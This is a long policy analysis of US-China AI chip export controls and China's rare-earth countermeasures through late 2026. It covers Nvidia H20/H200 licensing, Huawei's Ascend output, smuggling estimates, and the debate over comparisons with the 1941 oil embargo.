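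That arrangement lasted about three months. On September 30, 2025, BIS published its affiliates rule, which automatically extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, immediately bringing thousands of subsidiaries under American controls. The same day, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers as far away as Mexico had to cut production because they lacked chips that cost a few cents each.

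On October 9 China announced its broadest controls yet. They added five more rare earths and, from December, would have required a license for goods made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials were to review case by case any sales for use in advanced chips, chipmaking machines or AI with military applications. China had copied the logic of the American foreign direct product rule and applied it to the chip industry, which that rule was meant to protect.

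Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and controls on "critical software". But on October 30 he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and both sides suspended measures for a year. The United States suspended the affiliates rule, and China suspended its October controls and its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. China kept its April licensing of seven rare earths, as Global Rift points out, and Washington kept the chip rules of 2022 to 2024. Both governments knew that each could still do the other serious harm.

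On November 9, 2026, both governments extended the truce by two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until January 10, 2027, and China extended its suspension of the new rare earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Such short extensions leave companies on both sides uncertain. A carmaker that cannot be sure of getting magnets in February has a reason to stock up or find another supplier now, even if China never uses the controls again.

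### How the United States behaved as the target

The rare-earth cutoff subjected Washington to the kind of denial it usually imposes on others, and it used most of the responses open to a target. It retaliated by restricting exports of design software and ethane. It also bargained and made concessions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that permission to sell the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets, and CSIS lists the H20 among the June concessions, along with an implicit promise of no new export controls on China. American officials had for years described the chip controls as a matter of national security and therefore not negotiable.

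The government also began a crash program to produce rare earths and magnets at home. MP Materials runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, at Mountain Pass in California, and until April 2025 it sent much of its output to China for processing. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in the company, becoming its largest shareholder. The department guaranteed a price of $110 a kilogram for the company's main product, a neodymium-praseodymium mixture, when the market price was around $60. It also promised that all the magnets from a planned new plant would have buyers for ten years. At those prices taxpayers would cover about $50 on every kilogram, so China could no longer put the mine out of business by selling more cheaply.

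In November 2025 the U.S. government also arranged $670 million in loans and investment for Vulcan Elements, a young magnet company in North Carolina. In January 2026 it reached a preliminary agreement to provide $1.6 billion to another producer, USA Rare Earth, and in February it announced a civilian mineral stockpile backed by a $10 billion loan.

This program, too, started before the 2025 cutoff. The Defense Department put more than $439 million into a domestic magnet supply chain between 2020 and early 2024. A government already worried about a supplier will have plans ready when the supplier acts, which matters for judging both the Chinese controls on chips' raw materials and the American response. The cutoff made the American government willing to spend more and to guarantee prices. MP Materials expects its new magnet plant to start up in 2028, three years after the first shortage,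 so American factories will still need Chinese licenses until then.

Nobody in Washington seriously proposed using force to get rare earths. The United States could restore most of the supply through a deal, the shortage hurt factories long before it could have weakened the armed forces, and war with China would have been ruinous. The case therefore shows a great power accepting painful terms from a rival, although the terms were much easier than those Japan faced in 1941. Washington had to give up some controls and tariffs but no territory.

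China has also used the same method on Japan, which has less to bargain with. In January 2026, during a quarrel over remarks by Japan's prime minister about defending Taiwan, China restricted exports to Japan. CSIS reports that Japan's imports of the affected Chinese products fell by 43 percent in the first two months, and its rare-earth imports by 78 percent. Japanese firms process some of these metals for American weapons and chip factories, so a long cutoff would also affect the United States.

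### The H20 and H200 reversals

American policy on what Nvidia could sell to China changed four times in 2025. In April the Trump administration required a license for the H20, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration promised to grant licenses, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue in exchange. In December, after his meeting with Xi, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share.

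The last and largest change came in January 2026, when BIS began to consider applications to export the H200 case by case, subject to security conditions. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the BIS scale, nearly seven times the H20's score and more than three times the limit set in 2022. The Blackwell chips, one generation newer, remained off limits.

Beijing hesitated to accept either offer. After Washington agreed to release the H20, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that the chip contained a hidden way to track or disable it, which the company denied. Officials also urged firms to avoid the chip. They may have been reacting in part to Lutnick, who had said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In September 2025 regulators told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia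 chip made for the Chinese market.

China's main planning agency insisted on approving each H200 purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but few chips were shipped. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

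That summer Beijing relented somewhat. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training AI models while still aiming for self-sufficiency. By August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000 H200s. Their American licenses allowed up to 100,000 each, but regulators wanted most of these kept in Hong Kong. According to Tom's Hardware, Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run them.

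Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the three months to October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17 that no further shipments were planned, without saying why or for how long, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At roughly $30,000 a chip, the quarter's sales would come to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the one million that ten buyers could have imported if each had a license for 100,000.

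Trade expectations explain much of why China turned down the chips when the United States offered them again. Washington had banned, released, taxed and upgraded these chips within a year, so a Chinese company that built its data centers around them could lose its supplier at any time. Each H200 sold in China would also take a sale from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, whose growth Beijing wanted to protect. ByteDance and Tencent seem to have wanted the chips, but the government held both firms back, accepting weaker AI companies for now in the hope of depending less on the United States later.

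### New controls during the truce

After the Busan meeting, Washington postponed nearly every export control that might offend China, according to CSIS. The postponements ended on November 19, 2026, when a BIS rule on remote access took effect. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting time on them in data centers abroad, which the earlier rules mostly allowed. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop them from using these rentals to get around existing restrictions.

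The rule controls the supply of chips, not the rental contracts. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold is a combined score of 12 million, and that operators must add up the scores of data centers that work together as one. The threshold equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train leading models. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

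BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on. American-owned customers in those countries are exempt. At the same time, it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days and Trump's officials had refused to enforce since May 2025.

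The timing of the remote-access rule had more to do with American politics than with Beijing, which had proposed controls on AI technology a month earlier. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had lobbied for the H200 sales, and his departure left the company with less influence when Congress was already asking how Nvidia's chips reached China.

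A few days after the rule took effect, China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). It may have judged that the wider truce mattered more than retaliating quickly, or it may be waiting for the January deadlines to respond.

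Congress may go further. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so provisions that stay in it usually become law. A president can loosen a BIS rule as part of a trade deal but could not do the same with a ban set by statute. That would make the denial more credible to American allies and harder for China to bargain over.

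Beijing had already objected to the three measures in July, when lawmakers first tried to attach them. It complained that they endangered global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Which Chinese moves were retaliation

Dates alone are poor evidence that a Chinese measure was retaliation, because the United States has acted so often that almost any Chinese measure would follow an American one. Other useful evidence includes whether China had time to prepare the measure as a response, whether it targeted the country whose action came before it, and whether China later withdrew it as part of a deal.

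| Chinese measure | What came just before | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Law, October 2020 | Limits on Huawei | Planned; a first draft appeared in 2017 |
| Gallium and germanium licenses, July 2023 | Dutch limits on lithography | Planned powers, retaliatory timing |
| Ban on three metals for the US, December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory, one day earlier | Retaliation |
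| Licenses for seven rare earths, April 2025 | American tariffs, two days earlier | Retaliation for tariffs |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Affiliates rule, nine days earlier | Prepared earlier, released as retaliation |
| Controls on Japan, January 2026 | Japanese remarks on Taiwan | Retaliation in a separate dispute |
| Draft controls on AI technology, October 2026 | No single American move | Mostly planned |

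The October 2025 controls are the clearest mixture of preparation and reaction. Chinese officials could hardly have drafted worldwide licensing rules, with a minimum value and special treatment for particular kinds of chips, in nine days that included the country's longest autumn holiday. They had probably kept the rules ready and waited for a reason to use them. The 2020 law, which CSIS describes as closely modeled on the American system, gave them the legal means.

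Two of the strongest Chinese measures had little to do with chips. China imposed the April 2025 rare-earth licensing requirements because of tariffs, and the United States would probably have faced a shortage that spring even if it had never restricted an AI chip. The chip controls still mattered. They had shown China for years that it might need a chokepoint of its own, and the American warning about Huawei's chips in May 2025 helped bring China's already slow licensing nearly to a stop.

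China's draft of October 16, 2026, would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalog of technologies that Chinese companies may not export freely. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the military or the government. The commerce ministry said it had revised the catalog routinely since 2001 and was not targeting any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

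The draft's contents mostly support the ministry. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and research papers, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that foreigners could still use Chinese models through programming interfaces. American companies would lose little that they need, so the draft would be weak as counter-denial. It looks more like an attempt to keep China's best work from leaving the country, the same concern that led Bucy's panel in 1976 to put controls on know-how ahead of controls on products.

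Changes described as routine can still do harm. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok to an American buyer, China added recommendation algorithms to the same catalog. This gave it a veto over the sale, which it used as a bargaining chip for five years.

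## What the cutoff did to China's chip industry, 2022 to December 2026

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022, so its chip industry would have grown even without the American controls. The controls have left Chinese AI companies with much less computing power than they wanted. They have also given Chinese buyers a reason to accept domestic chips and machines they used to avoid, which may end China's dependence sooner.

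### Missed targets before 2022

The Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion), and a second in 2019 with 204 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan announced in 2015, called for domestic production to meet 40 percent of China's chip demand by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The market research firm IC Insights estimated the 2020 figure at about 16 percent, with foreign-owned plants in China making more than half of that. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the share of demand met by production in China at about 30 percent by 2025, and public spending on the effort at an estimated $150 billion.

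Some of the money was wasted. HSMC, a company in Wuhan, planned a plant costing nearly $20 billion and collapsed without selling a chip. But a lack of customers did more harm. A Chinese company that could buy from Nvidia or TSMC had little reason to try a worse domestic product, and domestic suppliers could not improve much without customers who demanded better. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market.

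SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never allowed its export. Even without the machine, SMIC was selling a simple 7-nanometer chip for mining cryptocurrency by the summer of 2022, so the export controls imposed that October cannot have prompted the chip's development.

### New money and a coordinator

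In May 2024 the government created a third chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–30 economic plan called for "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. Provinces and cities have added their own programs. In January 2026 Zhejiang set a target of designing and making chips at 7 to 3 nanometers within five years, and in July Shanghai announced funds for "choke point" technologies (Nurmamat, 2026, *Shanghai to launch ‘choke point’ tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules*).

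Beijing has also created customers for Chinese chipmakers by restricting the use of foreign chips. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

Huawei links much of this effort. It designs AI chips and the memory that goes with them, works with SMIC on manufacturing processes, and is building its own factories. It also launched a toolmaker, SiCarrier, according to The Decoder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Huawei was coordinating companies and state institutes across the country to try to build an extreme-ultraviolet machine. A company that buys tools, makes chips and sells finished computers can test a new Chinese machine on its own production line, which partly solves toolmakers' old problem of finding customers.

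### Printing fine lines with older machines

The name "7-nanometer" refers to a generation of chips, not to the width of anything on them. An immersion deep-ultraviolet machine, which focuses its light through a film of water, cannot print lines much less than 76 nanometers apart in one pass. The closest lines on a 7-nanometer chip are roughly half that far apart. To make them, a factory can print every second line, shift the pattern, and print the lines in between. It can also coat both sides of each printed line with a thin film and remove the line, so that the film forms two lines in place of one. Doing this twice produces four. TSMC used these methods for its first 7-nanometer chips in 2018, before it switched to extreme-ultraviolet machines.

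Each extra pass adds another chance of a defect or a misplaced line. Suppose a chip has ten layers with very fine lines, and each pass has a 99 percent chance of leaving the chip undamaged. About 90 percent of chips survive with one pass per layer (0.99¹⁰), compared with 67 percent with four (0.99⁴⁰). The extra passes also take machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers.

Large chips are affected most, because each is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of working chips, called the yield, is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, contained two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimeters each, and many of them came from TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters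 each. If there were 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a hypothetical figure, 26 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, thinks yield was the likely reason for the switch to smaller dies.

SMIC does not publish its yields. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI chips were usable, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Many of those chips contain dies made by TSMC, so these figures are at best a rough guide to SMIC's yields.

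SMIC's newest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Huawei used the SMIC process for a phone processor, the Kirin 9030 Pro, in late 2025. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, cites an estimate that the processor performed about as well as one from a three-year-old flagship Android phone. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area.

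China has reportedly begun mass production of its own immersion machines, but it still has to show that they are reliable enough to give good yields. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines, but according to Reuters it had not made a working chip by the end of 2025. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects Chinese extreme-ultraviolet machines to arrive after 2030.

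### Memory is the tighter limit

SMIC can probably make enough processors for Huawei. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions of them a year.

High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of it abroad before the American ban of December 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, has only started to make it in quantity. The company was using about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 and may reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

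Huawei designed its current chips around the shortage of fast memory. It split the Ascend 950 into two versions with the same processor. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is for the first stage of a response, when a model reads the whole prompt at once and mostly does arithmetic. The 950DT gets the fast memory for the second stage, when the model writes its answer piece by piece and has to keep fetching data. The table shows Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output in 2026.

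| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower type, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of these 1.5 million chips therefore depend on foreign memory, two years after Washington banned its sale to China. The December 2024 memory rule may now constrain China more than the better-known October 2022 chip rule, and would have done so earlier if Chinese firms had not had time to stockpile.

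### Output and market share in 2026

Researchers compare companies' chip output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power on paper. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal about 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Hudson Institute, which uses newer Nvidia chips as its unit, estimates Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000 and Nvidia's at 6.89 million, or about 1 to 2 percent as much for Huawei.

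Huawei looks much stronger in sales within China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is plausible, since $12 billion a year averages $3 billion a quarter, more than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia sold there in its best recent quarter. Another Chinese designer, Cambricon, had a target of 500,000 AI chips for the year. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take half of the country's AI chip market.

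Chips are still in short supply in China, even though domestic firms have a large share of the market. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT chip by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The AI company DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of these chips in one data center in Inner Mongolia, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

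In September 2026 Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The earlier launch gives Huawei a better design to sell but does not increase its supply of memory. The Ascend 970 should follow in 2028, and each generation is meant to double the computing power of the last. Because SMIC's processes will improve only slightly, most of the increase has to come from putting more or larger dies in each package.

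Huawei is also connecting more chips together. Its newest system links up to 8,192, whereas Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. But data moving between distant chips in Huawei's system shares connections that can become congested. Huawei also plans to stack processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it isn't due until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips, made with much finer circuits, in 2028.

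### How much the controls delayed China

The most direct evidence of delay is that Huawei's chips once nearly matched Nvidia's in rated speed and now lag well behind. In 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei launched the Ascend 910, which could perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's A100, launched the following year, could perform 312 trillion. In 2026, the Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is about four years behind and will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

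This comparison isolates the effect of losing TSMC better than most, because Huawei already knew how to design a competitive chip. But much of that effect came from the 2020 rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC, before Washington restricted China as a whole. The comparison also leaves out software, where Huawei was always behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia.

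The fall in China's chip output in 2022 is weaker evidence that the controls delayed the industry. CSIS notes that output fell by 9.8 percent that year after the controls began, but the main controls came only in October. Output had been falling since early in the year, during pandemic lockdowns and a global slump in demand for electronics.

Chinese AI companies say the shortage has held them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Hudson Institute reports similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. AI executives everywhere complain about a lack of chips, so Huawei's price increase is better evidence than these statements. Still, Chinese firms plainly have fewer options when they run short.

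By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American models on public sale, although American labs had stronger unreleased models. That gap is surprisingly small given the 25-fold difference between Huawei's and Nvidia's output. Chinese labs also use smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, and American officials say the labs have narrowed the gap by training on the outputs of American models. Training one good model also takes only a small part of a country's computing power, so a shortage limits how many experiments a lab can run and how many customers it can serve before it stops the lab from producing a strong model.

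The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in foreign data centers. Such estimates from a lab are rare. Moonshot could have reason to exaggerate the delay to get help from Beijing, or to understate it to reassure investors. If the estimate is right, access to foreign computers has saved one of China's leading labs roughly six months per model.

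### Buying from someone else

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tested whether other countries sold China the products that the United States had restricted. Their paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Throwing sand in the chips*, uses monthly exports of 32 kinds of chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports to China of related products that were not restricted. If exports of the restricted products to China diverged from these comparison groups only after each rule took effect, the rule was probably the cause.

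American chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent, though this estimate was only weakly significant. American equipment exports showed no clear change. Equipment exports to China from the other economies studied rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year, with increases of 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. Taiwan was the exception. Its equipment exports to China fell by 38 percent and its chip exports by 26 percent. Because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, the fall in Taiwanese chip exports may reflect the American chip rules better than American exports do.

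The 66 percent figure holds only if China's own industrial policy did not increase demand for the restricted equipment at the same time. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for swings in Chinese demand across broader product groups, the estimated increase fell to about 37 percent. Trade codes also don't separate advanced machines from ordinary ones. Chinese firms were rushing to buy older, still-legal lithography machines before the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their own rules, so some of the increase was temporary stockpiling.

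Chinese toolmakers also gained customers. CSIS reports that their share of the domestic market rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, above the official target of 30 percent. They now supply 40 percent of the market for machines that etch silicon or lay thin films on it. The whole market was growing, so domestic and European suppliers could both sell more, while American firms lost market share to both. Most of the Chinese machines probably went into factories making older chips for cars and appliances, where China now has about half the world's capacity.

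The controls have hurt American companies. Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, economists at the New York Federal Reserve and elsewhere, found that American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese firms lost $130 billion in market value, along with profits and jobs. According to an Asia Society analysis, the controls will cripple American toolmakers, which need sales to pay for research. That has not happened so far, since many toolmakers were still selling more to China as its industry grew. They would have sold even more if Chinese factories had not been deliberately replacing American machines.

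### Signs of invention

Companies can switch to existing domestic products without anyone inventing anything. But a study cited by Bonnet and colleagues found that Chinese companies that had relied on American imports innovated more after American controls hit them, while their American suppliers innovated less. Hanlon found a similar pattern in British cotton spinning during the American Civil War. But firms that innovate more may still be reinventing things that foreigners can already make, and a country can do a great deal of that without catching up.

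TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* describes a Morgan Stanley analysis of 229 listings on Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology companies. About one in five companies that listed in 2026 were working on a technology for which China depends on foreigners, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were in or close to the chip industry. But Chinese regulators decide which companies may list and have been favoring these industries, so the increase reflects a change in official priorities at least as much as a change in what entrepreneurs can do.

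Some of Huawei's engineering does look new, since Western designers had little reason to link thousands of weaker chips or to fold circuits to make up for old lithography machines. CSIS argues that the controls have done more for real Chinese innovation than decades of industrial policy. It cites LightGen, a chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that computes with light and reportedly generates images faster than Nvidia's A100. But LightGen is a laboratory device, and researchers also work on optical computing in countries that can buy Nvidia chips freely, so the controls may have had little to do with it.

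### Smuggled and rented chips

Evasion of the export controls has reduced the delay they caused. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s.

The researchers combined two estimates. The first started from court cases and news reports of chips leaving legal supply chains. These chips totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment to a company that sent it on to China. The researchers then adjusted for false accusations and undetected smuggling. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, basing this partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and arrived at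 a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. Both estimates rest on thin evidence about how much smuggling stays hidden.

Trade records give some independent support. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These mismatches can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third port, but this one is unusually large.

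Renting chips abroad has been easier than smuggling them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, most of them rented abroad or made in China. A second ChinaTalk analysis added up the work that Chinese AI systems were doing and reached almost the same number, though its author warned that the two estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

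If these figures are right, China had about a seventh of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, much more than Huawei's output alone would account for. The rule on remote access now threatens the computing power China rents abroad, but not the chips already in China.

### What China would have built anyway

Without the controls, the subsidies would have continued, and China would probably still have built most of its new factories for older chips. Bonnet and colleagues also attribute the growth in Chinese production mainly to plans made long before the controls. The big difference would have been at the top of the market, where Alibaba and ByteDance would have filled their data centers with Nvidia's best chips and TSMC would have gone on making Huawei's designs. SMIC might have had extreme-ultraviolet machines by 2020, which would have given it a better process than it has now.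 But Chinese firms would have had little reason to build such machines themselves or to put up with Huawei's software.

In this likely alternative, China has more computing power in 2026 but also depends more on foreign suppliers. People who think the controls backfired and people who think they gained time mostly disagree about which difference matters more.

CSIS argues that the export controls backfired. It says the Chinese government had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, and the threat of a cutoff persuaded them within a few years. The companies' engineers now report faults to Chinese suppliers, who fix them and sell a better product to the next customer. Epoch AI sees the same process beginning with Huawei's software, because AI labs that have to use Ascend chips show Huawei what needs fixing. Any American advantage may therefore be brief, and when it ends the United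 States will have lost customers as well as leverage.

The Hudson Institute argues that computing power is China's main weakness in AI and that the controls will preserve the American lead if Washington enforces them. Epoch AI's projections support the first claim. If Huawei uses only Chinese memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide would raise that to 11 percent. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

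On the evidence so far, the controls have clearly delayed China's progress in AI chips. They also appear to have sped up its switch to domestic products most in ordinary chipmaking tools, where it was closest to succeeding. It is uncertain whether this faster switch will extend to AI chips. Etching machines and older lithography machines are steps toward an independent supply of AI chips, but China could master both and still lack extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

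### When a delay is worth having

Both sides can be right, because controls can delay a rival for a short time and also end its dependence sooner. Suppose that under the controls China is short of computing power until 2034 and needs no foreign chips after that. Without the controls, it would have plenty of computing power throughout but would depend on foreign suppliers until 2040. If AI becomes decisive for military or economic power in 2029, the controls will have kept China behind when it mattered, and the loss of leverage in 2034 will matter little. If AI becomes decisive in 2037, China will already have its own supply, and the United States will have given up leverage it could still have used.

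The dates are invented, and forecasters disagree by more than a decade about the real ones. If the change were gradual, no single date would decide the outcome, because computing power would be useful every year. The value of the delay would then be the sum of what China could not do in each year of it, minus whatever the United States lost later.

A government that expects AI to become decisive late might prefer to keep selling to China and save the cutoff for when it is needed. That would keep Chinese firms dependent and Chinese toolmakers short of customers. But a late cutoff would do less at first, because China would already own millions of the best chips. Chinese leaders would probably have kept funding substitutes anyway after the ZTE ban of 2018, though with less help from Chinese companies.

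## Whether denying China AI chips makes an attack more likely

Several writers have compared American chip controls on China with the oil cutoff that preceded Pearl Harbor. In The National Interest's *Could Donald Trump’s War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* (2020), the political scientist Graham Allison asked whether, before the 2020 presidential election, the new ban on chips for Huawei could become a modern equivalent of the 1941 embargo. The investor Ray Dalio said in a television interview, "Chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). Some supporters of the controls also make the comparison. Washington Examiner's *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* calls the October 2022 rules necessary but compares them with the restrictions that led Japan to strike before it lost the means to fight.

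Andrew Latham, a professor of international relations, gives a fuller version in 19FortyFive's *The U.S.-China War of 2025 Could Begin over Trade and Tariffs*. He writes that Japan's leaders saw the oil cutoff as the end of their hopes of being a great power, and that China's leaders might come to see the gradual loss of advanced chips and chipmaking machines the same way. If they saw no way out, they might attack Taiwan before its defenses improved rather than accept slow decline. Latham does not expect war soon, and notes that China is richer than Japan was and more closely tied to world markets.

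The war in Latham's title did not happen in 2025, and no war followed the Huawei ban when it took effect in 2020. These cases are only weak evidence against the analogy, because a cutoff could make war several times more likely and war would still usually not follow. A more useful question is whether China faces the conditions that made waiting look so bad to Japan.

### How chips differ from oil

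Japan's oil stocks shrank every day, while the chips China already owns will keep working for years. But China can still fall behind, because the world's supply of AI chips is growing so fast. Suppose China starts with 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia adds 23 million in a year and Huawei adds 0.9 million for China, China's share falls from 14 percent to about 8 percent, even though it has lost no chips. (This ignores other chipmakers and anything China imports.) A smaller share means slower research and fewer customers for Chinese AI companies, but it does not stop China's ships from sailing, as running out of oil would have stopped Japan's.

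China also has a growing domestic substitute for imported chips. Japan's synthetic fuel plants could not have replaced imports before its stocks ran out, and its navy was losing ground to the American one. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, but China's leaders can expect a better supply of domestic chips in five years than they have now. That gives them a reason to wait, unless they expect an important outcome to depend on AI before then.

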